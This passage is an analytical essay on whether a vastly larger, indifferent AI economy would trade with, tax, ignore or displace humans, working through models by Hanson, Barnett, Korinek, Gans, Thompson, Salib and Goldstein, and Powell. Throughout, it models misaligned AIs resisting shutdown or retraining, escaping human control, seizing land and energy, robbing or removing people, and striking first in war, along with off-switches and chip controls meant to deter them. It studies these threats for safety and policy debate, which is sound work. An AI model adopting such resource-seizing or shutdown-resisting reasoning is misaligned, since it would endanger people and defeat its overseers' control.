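Yudkowsky objects mainly that the law compares trade with no trade and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading, but it would do better to take Sylvania's fields if they would save it two. For people and machines, the relevant comparison is between what a person produces and what machines could produce with the resources that keep that person alive. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply very roughly 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run several of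 today's most powerful AI chips. An indifferent, unrestrained AI would keep the person alive only if their work was worth more than the chips' work, after subtracting the cost of the chips and panels.

### Work that machines are too busy to do

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with a new preface in 2026) is probably the best-known attempt to apply Ricardo's law to AI. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but he argues that each task an AI performs uses computing power that could have gone to something else, while human brains and muscles use none. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his own time is worth more in meetings.

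In Smith's numerical example, an AI doctor can use one unit of computing power to give an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it on the patient would waste $1,000. The patient therefore sees the human doctor, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

The result depends heavily on the $2,000 price. If computing power became more plentiful and its price fell to $900 a unit, the patient would gain $100 from seeing the AI doctor, and the human doctor could charge no more than $100 without losing the patient. At $800, the patient would gain $200, as much as from a free appointment with the human. Below $800, the human doctor could not get the work even by offering it for free. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might pay very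 little.

Smith argues that more AI makes society richer, and that richer people want more of what AI can do, which pushes the opportunity cost of computing power back up without limit. This is his answer to people who say that computing power will become extremely cheap. He is right that an opportunity cost exists as long as there is a choice about where to use the machines, but economists who have modelled it disagree about whether it rises, stays level or falls as machines multiply. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, written in reply to Smith, objects more generally that the law of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in conditions far from those it was designed for.

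Smith identifies the most important assumption, which is that AI is limited by something people don't need, such as computing power. In that case, comparative advantage protects people. But people also need energy, and if builders could turn any amount of it into more computing power, AI owners might bid up its price until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He mentions the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and households sometimes run short.

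He gives two reasons to think this won't happen. Chips are very hard to make, and the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so energy may never be the only bottleneck. Most governments would also step in before people starved. In the 2026 preface he puts more weight on the second reason and describes the essay as an argument for some limit on data centres, because the real danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy". This is a large concession, because people would then keep their well-paid jobs only if governments reserved land and energy for them, and that depends more on people's influence over governments than on Ricardo's law.

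### Three models of wages

In his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson tried to explain how machines could raise wages for two centuries and then lower them. In his model, output requires many jobs, and doing any one of them better makes the others more valuable. Either a person or a computer can do each job, but people have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others. When computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs at which people are relatively worst. This makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages rise.

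In Hanson's model, computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper, and people move into the jobs that remain. Wages keep rising as long as output per person grows faster than the human share of jobs shrinks. Eventually computers do nearly everything. If there is a limit to how much better people are than computers at the last few jobs, wages then fall almost as fast as the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. World output would meanwhile double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

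Hanson describes one exception, in which customers insist on human service for its own sake, perhaps because a human waiter confers status. People might then keep a fixed share of total income, and their wages would rise with the machine economy. An indifferent AI would have no reason to pay extra for a human waiter, so the customers would have to be people who owned enough of the machine economy to afford one. Hanson also thinks people could become rich even without such jobs if they kept a constant fraction of all capital.

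He also cited a projection that this very fast growth would start around 2025. World output still grows by about 3% a year, so the projection was too early, but wages could still rise and fall in the order he described.

Restrepo reaches a milder conclusion. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the ability to do any human work given enough computing power, exists and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and writing novels probably isn't. Machines end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, though some people may do it alongside them. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

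Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is the computing power available, C is the computing power that would be needed to replicate all human work, and A is how much output each unit adds. A person's wage is A times the computing power that their work saves. If replicating an hour of an accountant's work took 50 units and each unit could produce $2 worth of goods elsewhere, the accountant would earn $100 an hour.

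In this model machines produce AQ and people produce AC, so the ratio of machine to human output is Q/C. As that ratio rises, the human share of output shrinks, but the accountant earns $100 an hour whether the ratio is 10 or 1,000. People doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise machines would replace them too.

Restrepo's figures also suggest how far away a tenfold economy might be. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers could manage about 10²¹ in 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replicating a person's work takes as many calculations as a brain performs, a machine economy ten times the size of the human one would need about 1 million to 80 million times the computing power of 2023, though better software could reduce this enormously.

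Restrepo also argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AGI. A small group of workers could set up an area without AGI and produce what they did before. Because a competitive market already puts workers where they add most to output, they must earn at least that much in the AGI economy. An individual's wage could still fall, since the guarantee covers only the total. If computing power is plentiful and only software limits automation, a worker's pay drops suddenly once software can do the last of their tasks, whereas wages change gradually if computing power is the limit.

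The argument has the same gap as the one about Sylvania, because the area without AGI would need land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both and that, even if it didn't, total income from wages and land would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." Humanity as a whole owns the land at present, but that "we" includes both landlords and tenants, and a tenant doesn't benefit when the landlord's income rises.

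Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes land the centre of his argument. (A subsistence wage is the pay that just covers what a person needs to stay alive.) He starts from a standard formula for output, which with slightly different letters is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᶜ × Hᵇ, with a + b + c = 1.

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, H is hectares of land and A is the level of technology. If somebody duplicated the whole Earth, including the land, output would double and wages would stay the same. In reality, AGI can multiply labour and capital but can't add much land. Each worker then has less land to work with, adds less to output and earns less.

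The size of this effect depends on b, the share of income that goes to landowners. If labour and capital both grew elevenfold, with no improvement in technology, wages would fall by 11% if land's share were 5%, and by 38% if it were 20%. If both grew a thousandfold, the falls would be 29% and 75%. The fall is modest at first, and better technology could easily outweigh it, as Barnett thinks it will for many years. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines lowers wages and nothing raises them again.

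When all workers are human, subsistence sets a floor on wages, because people who can't afford food die and the survivors' labour becomes scarcer. AGI removes this floor, because machines will keep multiplying as long as a machine can earn its own upkeep, which may be much less than a human needs. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He stresses that this forecast is only about wages, since people could also live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

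The three models' results for wages differ mainly because their assumptions about scarcity differ. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper relative to everything else, while in Restrepo's the value of computing power settles at a constant level and nothing else is scarce. Barnett's model adds something permanently scarce that workers need. None of the models shows wages recovering simply because the machine economy has become much larger than the human one.

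### The rent on land

Barnett's formula also determines the rent on land. In a competitive market, a hectare earns what one more hectare would add to output, which is

rent = ∂Y/∂H = bY/H.

If b and H stay the same, rent rises in proportion to total output. Adding a machine economy ten times the size of an unchanged human one raises total output from 1 to 11, so rent per hectare rises elevenfold.

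Someone whose income has not changed can then rent one eleventh as much land. Suppose a family spends a fifth of its income on land, counting the land under its home and the land that grows its food. It would now need 2.2 times its income to keep using the same amount. A family that owns its land can stay on it or rent it out, and the rent would buy eleven times as much as before.

Higher wages would not necessarily help the tenants. An hour's wage is aY/L in this model, which pays the rent on (a/b) × (H/L) hectares, regardless of output. Technology that raises wages raises rents by the same proportion, so what matters is the amount of land per worker, counting machines as workers. If labour and capital grow elevenfold and land's share is 5%, wages fall by 11% measured in goods in general but by 91% measured in land.

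People without land therefore do worse in the competition for inputs as the machine economy grows. For this to happen, AIs only need to outbid them for land, whether or not they regard them as rivals.

The assumption that land keeps a constant share of income may be too gloomy, because firms can save land when it becomes expensive, for example by building upwards. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one input can replace another, and a constant share corresponds to an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is σ and growth comes from adding machines and equipment, rent rises in proportion to output Y raised to the power 1/σ.

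| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in rent when total output grows 11-fold | Rise in rent when total output grows 1,001-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (land is easy to replace) | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| 2 | 3.3-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 11-fold | 1,001-fold |
| 0.5 (land is hard to replace) | 121-fold | Not possible |

Easy substitution protects tenants considerably, but rents still rise in every row. In the last row, if land's share starts at 5%, total output cannot exceed 20 times its original level without better technology, because land becomes the bottleneck.

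Rents also depend on how buyers spend the money they save when machines make other goods cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with a good that machines produce, a good in fixed supply and a good that serves as money. In this model, rents rise sharply if people spend their savings on the fixed good, but barely change if they buy more machine-made goods. How much of the fixed good each person gets depends on both their purchasing power and how much of it they owned at the start. An AI that put all its savings into more machines would still push up rents wherever those machines needed sites and power.

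Expansion into space could change the result completely. If a site in orbit served a machine as well as a hectare on Earth and cost $10,000 a year, no machine would pay more than $10,000 for the hectare, whether the output ratio was ten or a million. This is the best economic argument that growth might eventually reduce competition, since a larger machine economy could probably build cheaper rockets. But people's protection would depend on the price of orbital sites, not the size of the machine economy, and at first that price might be far more than a tenant could pay.

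### Humans and machines on the same land

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has argued for years that economists should take scarcity of this kind more seriously. *The Economics of Transformative AI* argues that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing, so we should not expect AI to make everything cheap. In a lecture with the same title, he explains that land limited production for most of history, while labour was plentiful. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input, and he says AI could reverse this.

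Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) models humans and machines as two populations of the same kind. Each supplies labour and uses up resources to maintain itself and multiply. As Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. Both draw on a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

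Whether humans benefit from machines depends first on how productive the machines are. Each additional machine makes the land more crowded, so it adds less to total output than the average worker produces. If land's share of income is 20%, a machine has to produce at least 1.25 times as much as a person per unit of upkeep for people to gain from it. Below that level, machines compete with people for resources, while above it the economy can support more people with machines than without them, a relationship Korinek calls symbiotic.

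In Korinek's model, weak machines compete with people and strong ones help them, but the happy outcome assumes that people own all the land and that machines receive only their upkeep. The model therefore supports the claim about size less than it seems to. Suppose, for example, that machines produce ten times as much as people for each unit of upkeep and land's share is again 20%. Machines multiply until one more would only just cover its own upkeep. At that point total output is about 4,000 times what people could produce alone, but a human worker's wage is only a tenth of subsistence. If people own the land, their rents come to about 800 times what the original population needs to live on. If machines own it, a person living on wages earns even less, about 8% of subsistence. The exact figures aren't important, because they come from a very simple formula, but the machine economy is thousands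 of times larger than the human one in both cases.

Korinek's main result is that as machines become ever more productive, both the value of human labour and the number of humans go to zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that AIs own no property and people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep. The second is that AIs have no use for any of the scarce resources that people's consumption requires, which Schmidhuber expects once machines move to the asteroid belt. The third is that human labour is essential for producing something the AIs can't do without. A high ratio of AI to human output doesn't by itself satisfy any of these conditions.

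Korinek thinks the first condition might be hard to maintain. An intelligent machine could earn more than its upkeep and save the difference because its owner can't fully check what it is doing, just as managers sometimes enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), a talk from later the same year, adds that AIs might accumulate resources because they are more productive or more patient than people, or might take them by force. Possible policies listed in the talk include a guaranteed subsistence income for people and a "human reservation", meaning property rights that only humans can hold. The human reservation resembles Smith's limit on land and energy for data centres.

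### An economy without human buyers

Some people think machines will always need human customers. They argue that if AI takes all the jobs, nobody will be able to buy what it makes, so the owners of AI will have to give people money to keep their businesses going. If this were true, a larger machine economy would need more human spending, and its owners would have a strong reason to keep people prosperous.

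In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2026) argues that it is a fallacy to think an AI economy would depend on human demand. Someone with a lot of food could find plenty of demand by feeding lions, but the lions wouldn't give much in return. Firms sell things to get something back, and an AI company can provide that as well as a person can. It can buy electricity, do work for other AI companies and use its earnings to buy more electricity. If such an economy seems to lack a purpose, cousin_it suggests thinking of growth as the final product, with each company acquiring land to produce more and acquire more land.

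Korinek had reached the same conclusion in 2018. At one extreme of his model, machines produce only for machines and the economy works perfectly well. His reasoning seems sound. Today's AI companies depend on human customers because people have nearly all the money, but that dependence would end if AI systems came to own a large share of it.

Economic statistics might not reveal the change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI activity that uses up resources without serving anybody's real aims, such as agents trading with each other at high speed or filing automated lawsuits. This activity would count towards measured output, which could soar while less and less remained for people to consume. A high output ratio could therefore coincide with falling human living standards, even if every firm still had customers.

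cousin_it expects people to end up like the small animals in a video game about building factories. When one of them asks a factory owner to leave it some water in exchange for twigs, the owner refuses, because water is worth more than twigs to the other factories. It is a vivid picture of Barnett's argument, but the animals in it don't own the water. If they did, and somebody enforced their ownership, the factory owner would have to pay for it and the animals could become rich. cousin_it also assumes that competition between AI companies would force all of them to behave in the same way, which leaves out the possibility that laws, or an agreement between the companies, might hold them back.

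### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they are wrong about why. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping other insects off crops or checking whether a building's foundations were rotting, and people cannot get most of these services by force.

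Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She raises their pay to $5 to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria produces about 50 grams of crumbs. So $5 a day would pay for a clean cafeteria floor, in a country where light cleaning costs about $35 an hour. According to Grace, the trade doesn't happen because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may not have the memory to keep a promise. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they won't face this obstacle.

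Grace concedes that the comparison is also too favourable to humans in one respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas there may eventually be nothing that people do better than AI. Ricardo's law partly answers this, because people could still do the work at which their disadvantage was smallest. Upkeep is the harder problem. A million ants are worth hiring because together they live on $5 a day, but a person needs food, a home and land for both. People's ability to communicate with AI makes a deal possible, but their work may still be worth less than the land and energy they use.

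People with little to sell could still benefit from being able to communicate. Grace points out that if we could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey, both sides would gain, because we wouldn't have to spend effort killing them. People living on land that an AI wanted could similarly agree to move in exchange for a comfortable life elsewhere. How much they could get would depend on how much effort it would take to remove them by force.

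## Game models of taking, trading and ignoring

Whether an AI would buy people's land or drive them off it depends on what it would gain each way and on how people could respond. Several economists, lawyers and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model powerful AIs that do not care about people. None of their models includes the output ratio. In these models, the outcome depends on strength, patience and the losses from fighting, so the size of the machine economy matters only if it changes one of these.

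### Strength in the jungle

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a "jungle" economy in which people get what they want by force, rather than by exchange as in most economic models. People are ranked by strength, and each can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot join forces. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) adds an AI that starts with no resources and whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is stronger than every human and would always benefit from more resources, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything.

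The AI needs superior strength for this, but not a large economy. It owns nothing at the start, so the output ratio is zero when it begins to rob people. An AI with vast factories but slightly less strength than the strongest human could take nothing from that person. Nobody is too poor to rob, because robbery in the jungle uses no time or resources. A supermarket chain, by contrast, ignores a lemonade stand partly because driving it out of business would use up a manager's time.

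Gans describes several cases in which the AI does not take everything. It may want only a limited amount, which is satiation again. It may also have no use for some resources, since a paperclip factory needs certain metals and cannot do much with a wheat field. The AI can spend resources on learning to make paperclips from other things, but it will stop when another unit spent on research yields less than one more unit of usable material.

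An AI may also have to use resources to become strong. Suppose that people hold equal amounts, adding up to 1, and that an AI must use y² to become stronger than a fraction y of them. Its net gain from robbing that fraction is y − y², which is highest when y is one half. It therefore robs the weaker half of humanity, uses half of what it takes to become strong, and leaves the stronger half alone. If becoming strong took half as many resources, the AI would rob everybody. Any people it spares are the hardest to overpower, whereas under the claim about size it would spare those who matter least.

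Gans also argues that a paperclip AI might restrain itself. He assumes that an AI can become much stronger only by building a separate AI that specialises in accumulating power. That second AI would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take everyone's resources, including its maker's, and paperclip production would stop. The paperclip AI has the same difficulty controlling its creations as people have controlling theirs, so it foresees this outcome and never switches the second AI on. It therefore stays too weak to take resources and trades for them instead.

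The argument depends on the assumption about separate AIs. Gans grants that the danger returns if an AI can strengthen itself while keeping its original goal. It seems an AI could do that by running on more computers or buying a fleet of armed drones. A government could also build a power-seeking AI without waiting for a paperclip AI to do it. And tenants would still face higher rents even if AIs only traded, so I disagree with Gans's conclusion that people can't lose in that case.

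### Sanctions, rivals, taxes and credit

In Thompson's model, which he revised in June 2026, an indifferent superintelligence wants zinc that people own, and stealing it has consequences. Thompson asks when the superintelligence would trade instead, and he weakens people's position step by step.

At first people can still punish the AI, for example by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains more from stealing than from trading if nobody punishes it, and less if somebody does. People will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than losing the zinc. In that case, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. Thompson accepts that people may put up with minor thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

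Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, and that people can move part of their production into a rival's territory. If the local AI takes everything, it gets a lot once but much less afterwards, so it may prefer to take a moderate amount so that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It probably works better for skills and some machinery, which people can take with them, than for farmland and mines, which they have to leave behind and which would be most useful to a growing machine economy.

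If a single AI rules everywhere, people have no way out. Thompson relies here on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictators, in which a ruler who expects to stay in power benefits from his subjects' prosperity and so taxes them instead of plundering them. The AI will prefer taxing to stealing if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

S is what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything. People then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later period. T is what it gets in every period if it instead sets a tax that leaves people enough to keep producing, and d is its discount factor. The left side is the discounted loss from ruining production, and the right side is the extra gain from taking everything now.

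Suppose that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so d must be at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, taxing and stealing are both worth 120 in total. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing only 190. If all three amounts were a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be two thirds. It also doesn't depend on what the AI owns besides its takings from people, so it would be the same for an AI that produced ten times as much as people and one that produced ten thousand times as much.

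Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers want to build short-sighted AIs, which would have less reason to seize power or resist shutdown. Thompson thinks this may make things worse, because a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would plunder. But an AI that expected its developers or a rival to replace it next year would have good reason to hurry, however many backups it had.

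The tax also protects people less than it may seem to. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to a slave owner, who would provide food, healthcare and education as long as they raised the value of what his slaves produced. The protection depends, too, on people's work being worth taxing, which Thompson justifies in a footnote by comparative advantage.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so future taxes cannot restrain it. People move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus, which the AI would steal, or just enough to live on. If they choose the second, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can do better by paying in advance for zinc that people will make later. Thompson took this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI after paying for it, and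 ignoring people is worth 40, the AI will offer credit when its discount factor is at least 0.8 and ignore people otherwise.

This would work only if people acted together, and Thompson treats them as a single player. Billions of households would each have to avoid building up stocks, even though having stocks would make each a little safer from hunger. The AI would rob the households that built them up.

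### When ignoring people pays

This last game includes the claim about size. Thompson ranks the AI's options, from best to worst, as stealing a large surplus, trading, ignoring people, and robbing people who produce only enough to live on. Ignoring such poor people is better than robbing them because any energy, computing power or attention the AI spent on the robbery would earn more elsewhere.

However, the ranking gives the claim only limited support. The AI ignores people only when they have almost nothing, and having much less than the AI is not enough. If the human economy kept producing what it does today while machines added a thousand times as much, people would still have a large surplus, and in this game the AI would steal it. Being ignored is also a poor outcome here, because the people ignored live at subsistence.

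A larger machine economy doesn't necessarily make robbery less attractive either. Suppose that a raid takes 100 hours of robot time and brings in goods worth $5,000. The AI gains from the raid if an hour of robot time would earn less than $50 elsewhere. The number of robots the AI owns doesn't matter, because an AI with a million robots can send one on the raid and keep the rest at work. The raid would be a waste of time if growth made robots so productive that an hour earned $200. But growth could instead make robots so plentiful that another hour earned only $10, and then the AI would raid people it had previously left alone. Economists disagree about which would happen, as they do about wages.

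### Clearing people off the land

The AIs in Thompson's model take what people produce, but they don't have the option of removing the people and using the land, mines and power stations themselves. What follows extends his model to include that option, which changes the results considerably.

Replacement means that the AI seizes what people have in store, pays a one-off cost K to remove them, and from the next period on earns R per period by using the land for machines. Replacement is worth S − K + dR/(1 − d), while taxing is worth T/(1 − d). In this example, S stays at 100, T stays at 40, and machines earn 50 per period from the land, slightly more than the tax.

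| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of replacement before the cost of removal | Highest removal cost at which replacement pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 550 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 5,050 | 1,050 |

Patience makes replacement more attractive here, whereas in Thompson's own model it protects people. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept a removal cost more than ten times everything it could steal in the first period, because it would benefit from the better use of the land for so long. If machines earned only 30 from the land, a patient AI would keep taxing even if removal were free.

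So the result depends mostly on whether R is greater than T. The tax can never exceed what people produce beyond their own upkeep, and it rises only if people become more productive. R rises with every improvement in machines, but it falls if equally good sites are available elsewhere, such as in orbit, because the AI then gains little by having this one. If land was worth more to machines than the surplus produced by the people living on it, those people could not save themselves by offering a higher tax. Refusing to produce would not help either, because the AI would then lose less by removing them and the land would be just as valuable.

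Thompson concludes that full-scale predation happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Adding replacement to the model removes the need for impatience, so even a perfectly patient AI could drive everybody off.

In his conclusion, Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. Such an AI would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect, such as pollution. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to stop, if both sides could define and enforce the bargain without too much trouble. The worse the damage, he argues, the harder people would try to raise the money.

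Even if people try harder to bribe the AI, they may not be able to pay enough. Suppose the machine economy would have to give up 1% of its output to keep Earth habitable. If it is 10 times the size of the human economy, that is a tenth of what people produce, which they could perhaps afford. If it grows to 1,000 times the size, the bribe becomes unaffordable, at ten times what people produce. It is also unclear what people could pay with, since Thompson assumes this AI is self-sufficient. They might offer something still scarce, such as land, but if the AI wanted their land, replacing them would be an option again.

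### Attack, ignore or trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use "ignore" in a different sense. They consider misaligned AIs of moderate power, which might escape human control but could not fight humanity without risk. People and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. An attack by people includes switching off or retraining an AI, while an attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

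| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

The two sides have the most in total if they ignore each other. But AIs do better by attacking, whether or not people attack. If people ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if people attack, they get 1,000 instead of nothing. The same is true of people, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

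The exact numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that whoever strikes first has an advantage and that the winner can use the loser's resources. Salib and Goldstein blame current law for part of the problem. An AI is its developer's property, and developers will usually want to replace a system whose goals differ from theirs. An AI that expects this has little to lose by resisting, so threatening it with further punishment does little to deter it.

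Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted is too fragile a remedy. If people keep AIs at work without deleting them, people give up some of the 5,000 they would get from a one-sided attack. The AIs must get more than 1,000, or they would do better to rebel. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. The arrangement needs more than 4,000 in total, so it works with 5,000 to divide but fails with 3,999. AIs would also doubt people's promise not to delete them, because people could profit by breaking it.

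Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would survive an attack to enforce it, but courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep bargaining as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

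They leave out discounting and say that including it would only increase the number of bargains needed. That is true only if the AI is patient. An endless series of bargains worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor from one bargain to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. To meet that condition, the AI's yearly discount factor would have to be at least 0.80 with one bargain a day, or at least 0.97 with one a week. The condition would be easy to meet in an economy with millions of bargains a day, so the proposal could still work there.

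A larger difficulty is that the model compares a whole history of trade with a single attack. An AI that has already made 1,667 bargains keeps the gains from them whatever it does next. Its choice should depend on whether future trade is worth more than an attack now, and it will face that choice again every day. Past trade may build trust, but it won't stop the AI from attacking once the AI expects little from further trade.

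Even when trade is worth more than war, peace is not certain. If either AIs or people expect the other side to attack, they do better by attacking first, so both mutual trade and mutual attack are stable. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people mean to cooperate.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post, varies the payoffs to allow for economic ties. An AI that runs supply chains and power grids but could manage without people gets 4,000 by attacking people who ignore it and 3,500 by leaving them in peace. Mutual attack is still the only stable outcome. If the AI relies heavily on people to maintain and expand its data centres, the payoffs become 3,000 and 4,000, and both peace and mutual attack are stable. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that peace depends on how much the AI needs people.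 A machine economy that reached a ratio of ten by building robots to do the maintenance would need people less.

### What happens when human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein recognise this difficulty. AIs could trade with people for land and other resources even if human work were worthless, but only until the resources had changed hands. After that, people would need work to offer. Like Noah Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time if AIs are short of chips, but not if they are short of energy. If energy were short, AIs would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

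They expect cooperation to survive large increases in AI capability. War destroys resources the winner would have wanted and carries some risk of defeat. It would also end the gains from hiring people, which they expect to grow as AIs become more capable. They think these incentives disappear only for an AI that could win with almost no losses, or that faced no real limits on what it could do, or both.

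This seems optimistic about trade because it leaves out the possibility that AIs replace people. Even an AI with some limits could earn more from people's land and energy than from their work, as Salib and Goldstein concede in the case of energy.

Salib and Goldstein reach almost the opposite conclusion about the strongest AIs from those who claim that a much larger AI economy would ignore humans. Both sides describe an AI that has nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain by trading with them, but Salib and Goldstein expect it to destroy humans, because their resources would still be useful to it and nothing would stop it. They think giving such an AI rights would make no difference.

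They would therefore try to prevent AIs from becoming that powerful. The law could make an AI's rights conditional on its not improving itself without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. People could also ensure that AIs would lose a lot by attacking. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. The chip system would work because AIs would find it hard to do without such chips, while people can live without them. It would be much less effective once the machine economy had chip factories that people could not reach.

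### Getting past parity

The claim about size is compatible with people and machines being rivals when they are similar in strength, but we can't infer from it how that rivalry would end.

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) why wars happen at all, since fighting destroys things and some peaceful division should therefore always leave both sides better off. Goldstein applied this reasoning to AIs and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of everything, each can expect 40% from fighting. A deal would save the remaining 20% for the two sides to share.

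Peace is possible between unequal parties too, but on worse terms for the weaker one. If machines were 99% sure of winning and war would destroy 20% of what was at stake, they would accept any deal that left people with up to 20.8%. If war would destroy only 0.1%, that limit would fall to 1.1%. Goldstein says that models like this don't apply to somebody who steps on an anthill, because that person loses practically nothing in the conflict. Someone who replied to *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the forum introduction to his paper, objected that working out how to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' problem.

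Two sides may fail to make a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely with AIs. AIs' test scores don't show how likely they are to win a war, nobody has fought a war between humans and AIs, and many people may assume that AIs could never be more than tools. Each side may also bluff.

A deal can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses this problem when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose machines have a 20% chance of winning a war this year but an 80% chance from next year on, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of everything in every year to come. If they wait, machines can expect 64% from fighting next year, so people can keep at most 36% from then on.

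Rather than fight, both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave people 70% of output, but next year the machines would have no reason to stick to it. If people have a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 6.4 times a year's total output to them, while waiting is worth at most 4.24 times, even if the machines let them have everything this year. People attack because they expect the machines to be perfectly rational and so to abandon the deal. Goldstein adds that the machines may see this coming and strike first.

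For patient players, Powell's condition for war is

D(1 − c) > c,

where D is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and c is the share of everything that war destroys. In the example D is 0.6 and c is 0.2, so the left side is 0.48 and war follows. With c at 0.2, any sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points would be enough. People in the example would wait only if their discount factor were below about 0.56, because only impatient people would let one good year make up for many bad ones.

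The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same 60-point shift were spread evenly over ten years, with a new agreement each year, the machines could offer people enough at every step to keep the peace. To see when the balance would move fastest, suppose that machine output doubles every year while human output stays the same and, for illustration, that the machines' chance of winning equals their share of total output.

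| Change in output ratio over one year | Machines' chance of winning | Shift in percentage points | War follows if it would destroy less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9% to 17% | 8 | 7% |
| 0.7 to 1.4 | 41% to 58% | 17 | 15% |
| 10 to 20 | 91% to 95% | 4 | 4% |
| 100 to 200 | 99.0% to 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The balance of power shifts most around parity and hardly at all once machines are far ahead. This is probably the best support that game theory gives to the claim about size. At a ratio of 100, people have already lost nearly all their power, so they gain little by attacking before they lose the rest. But the support is weaker than the table suggests, because a war against a much weaker opponent might also destroy much less.

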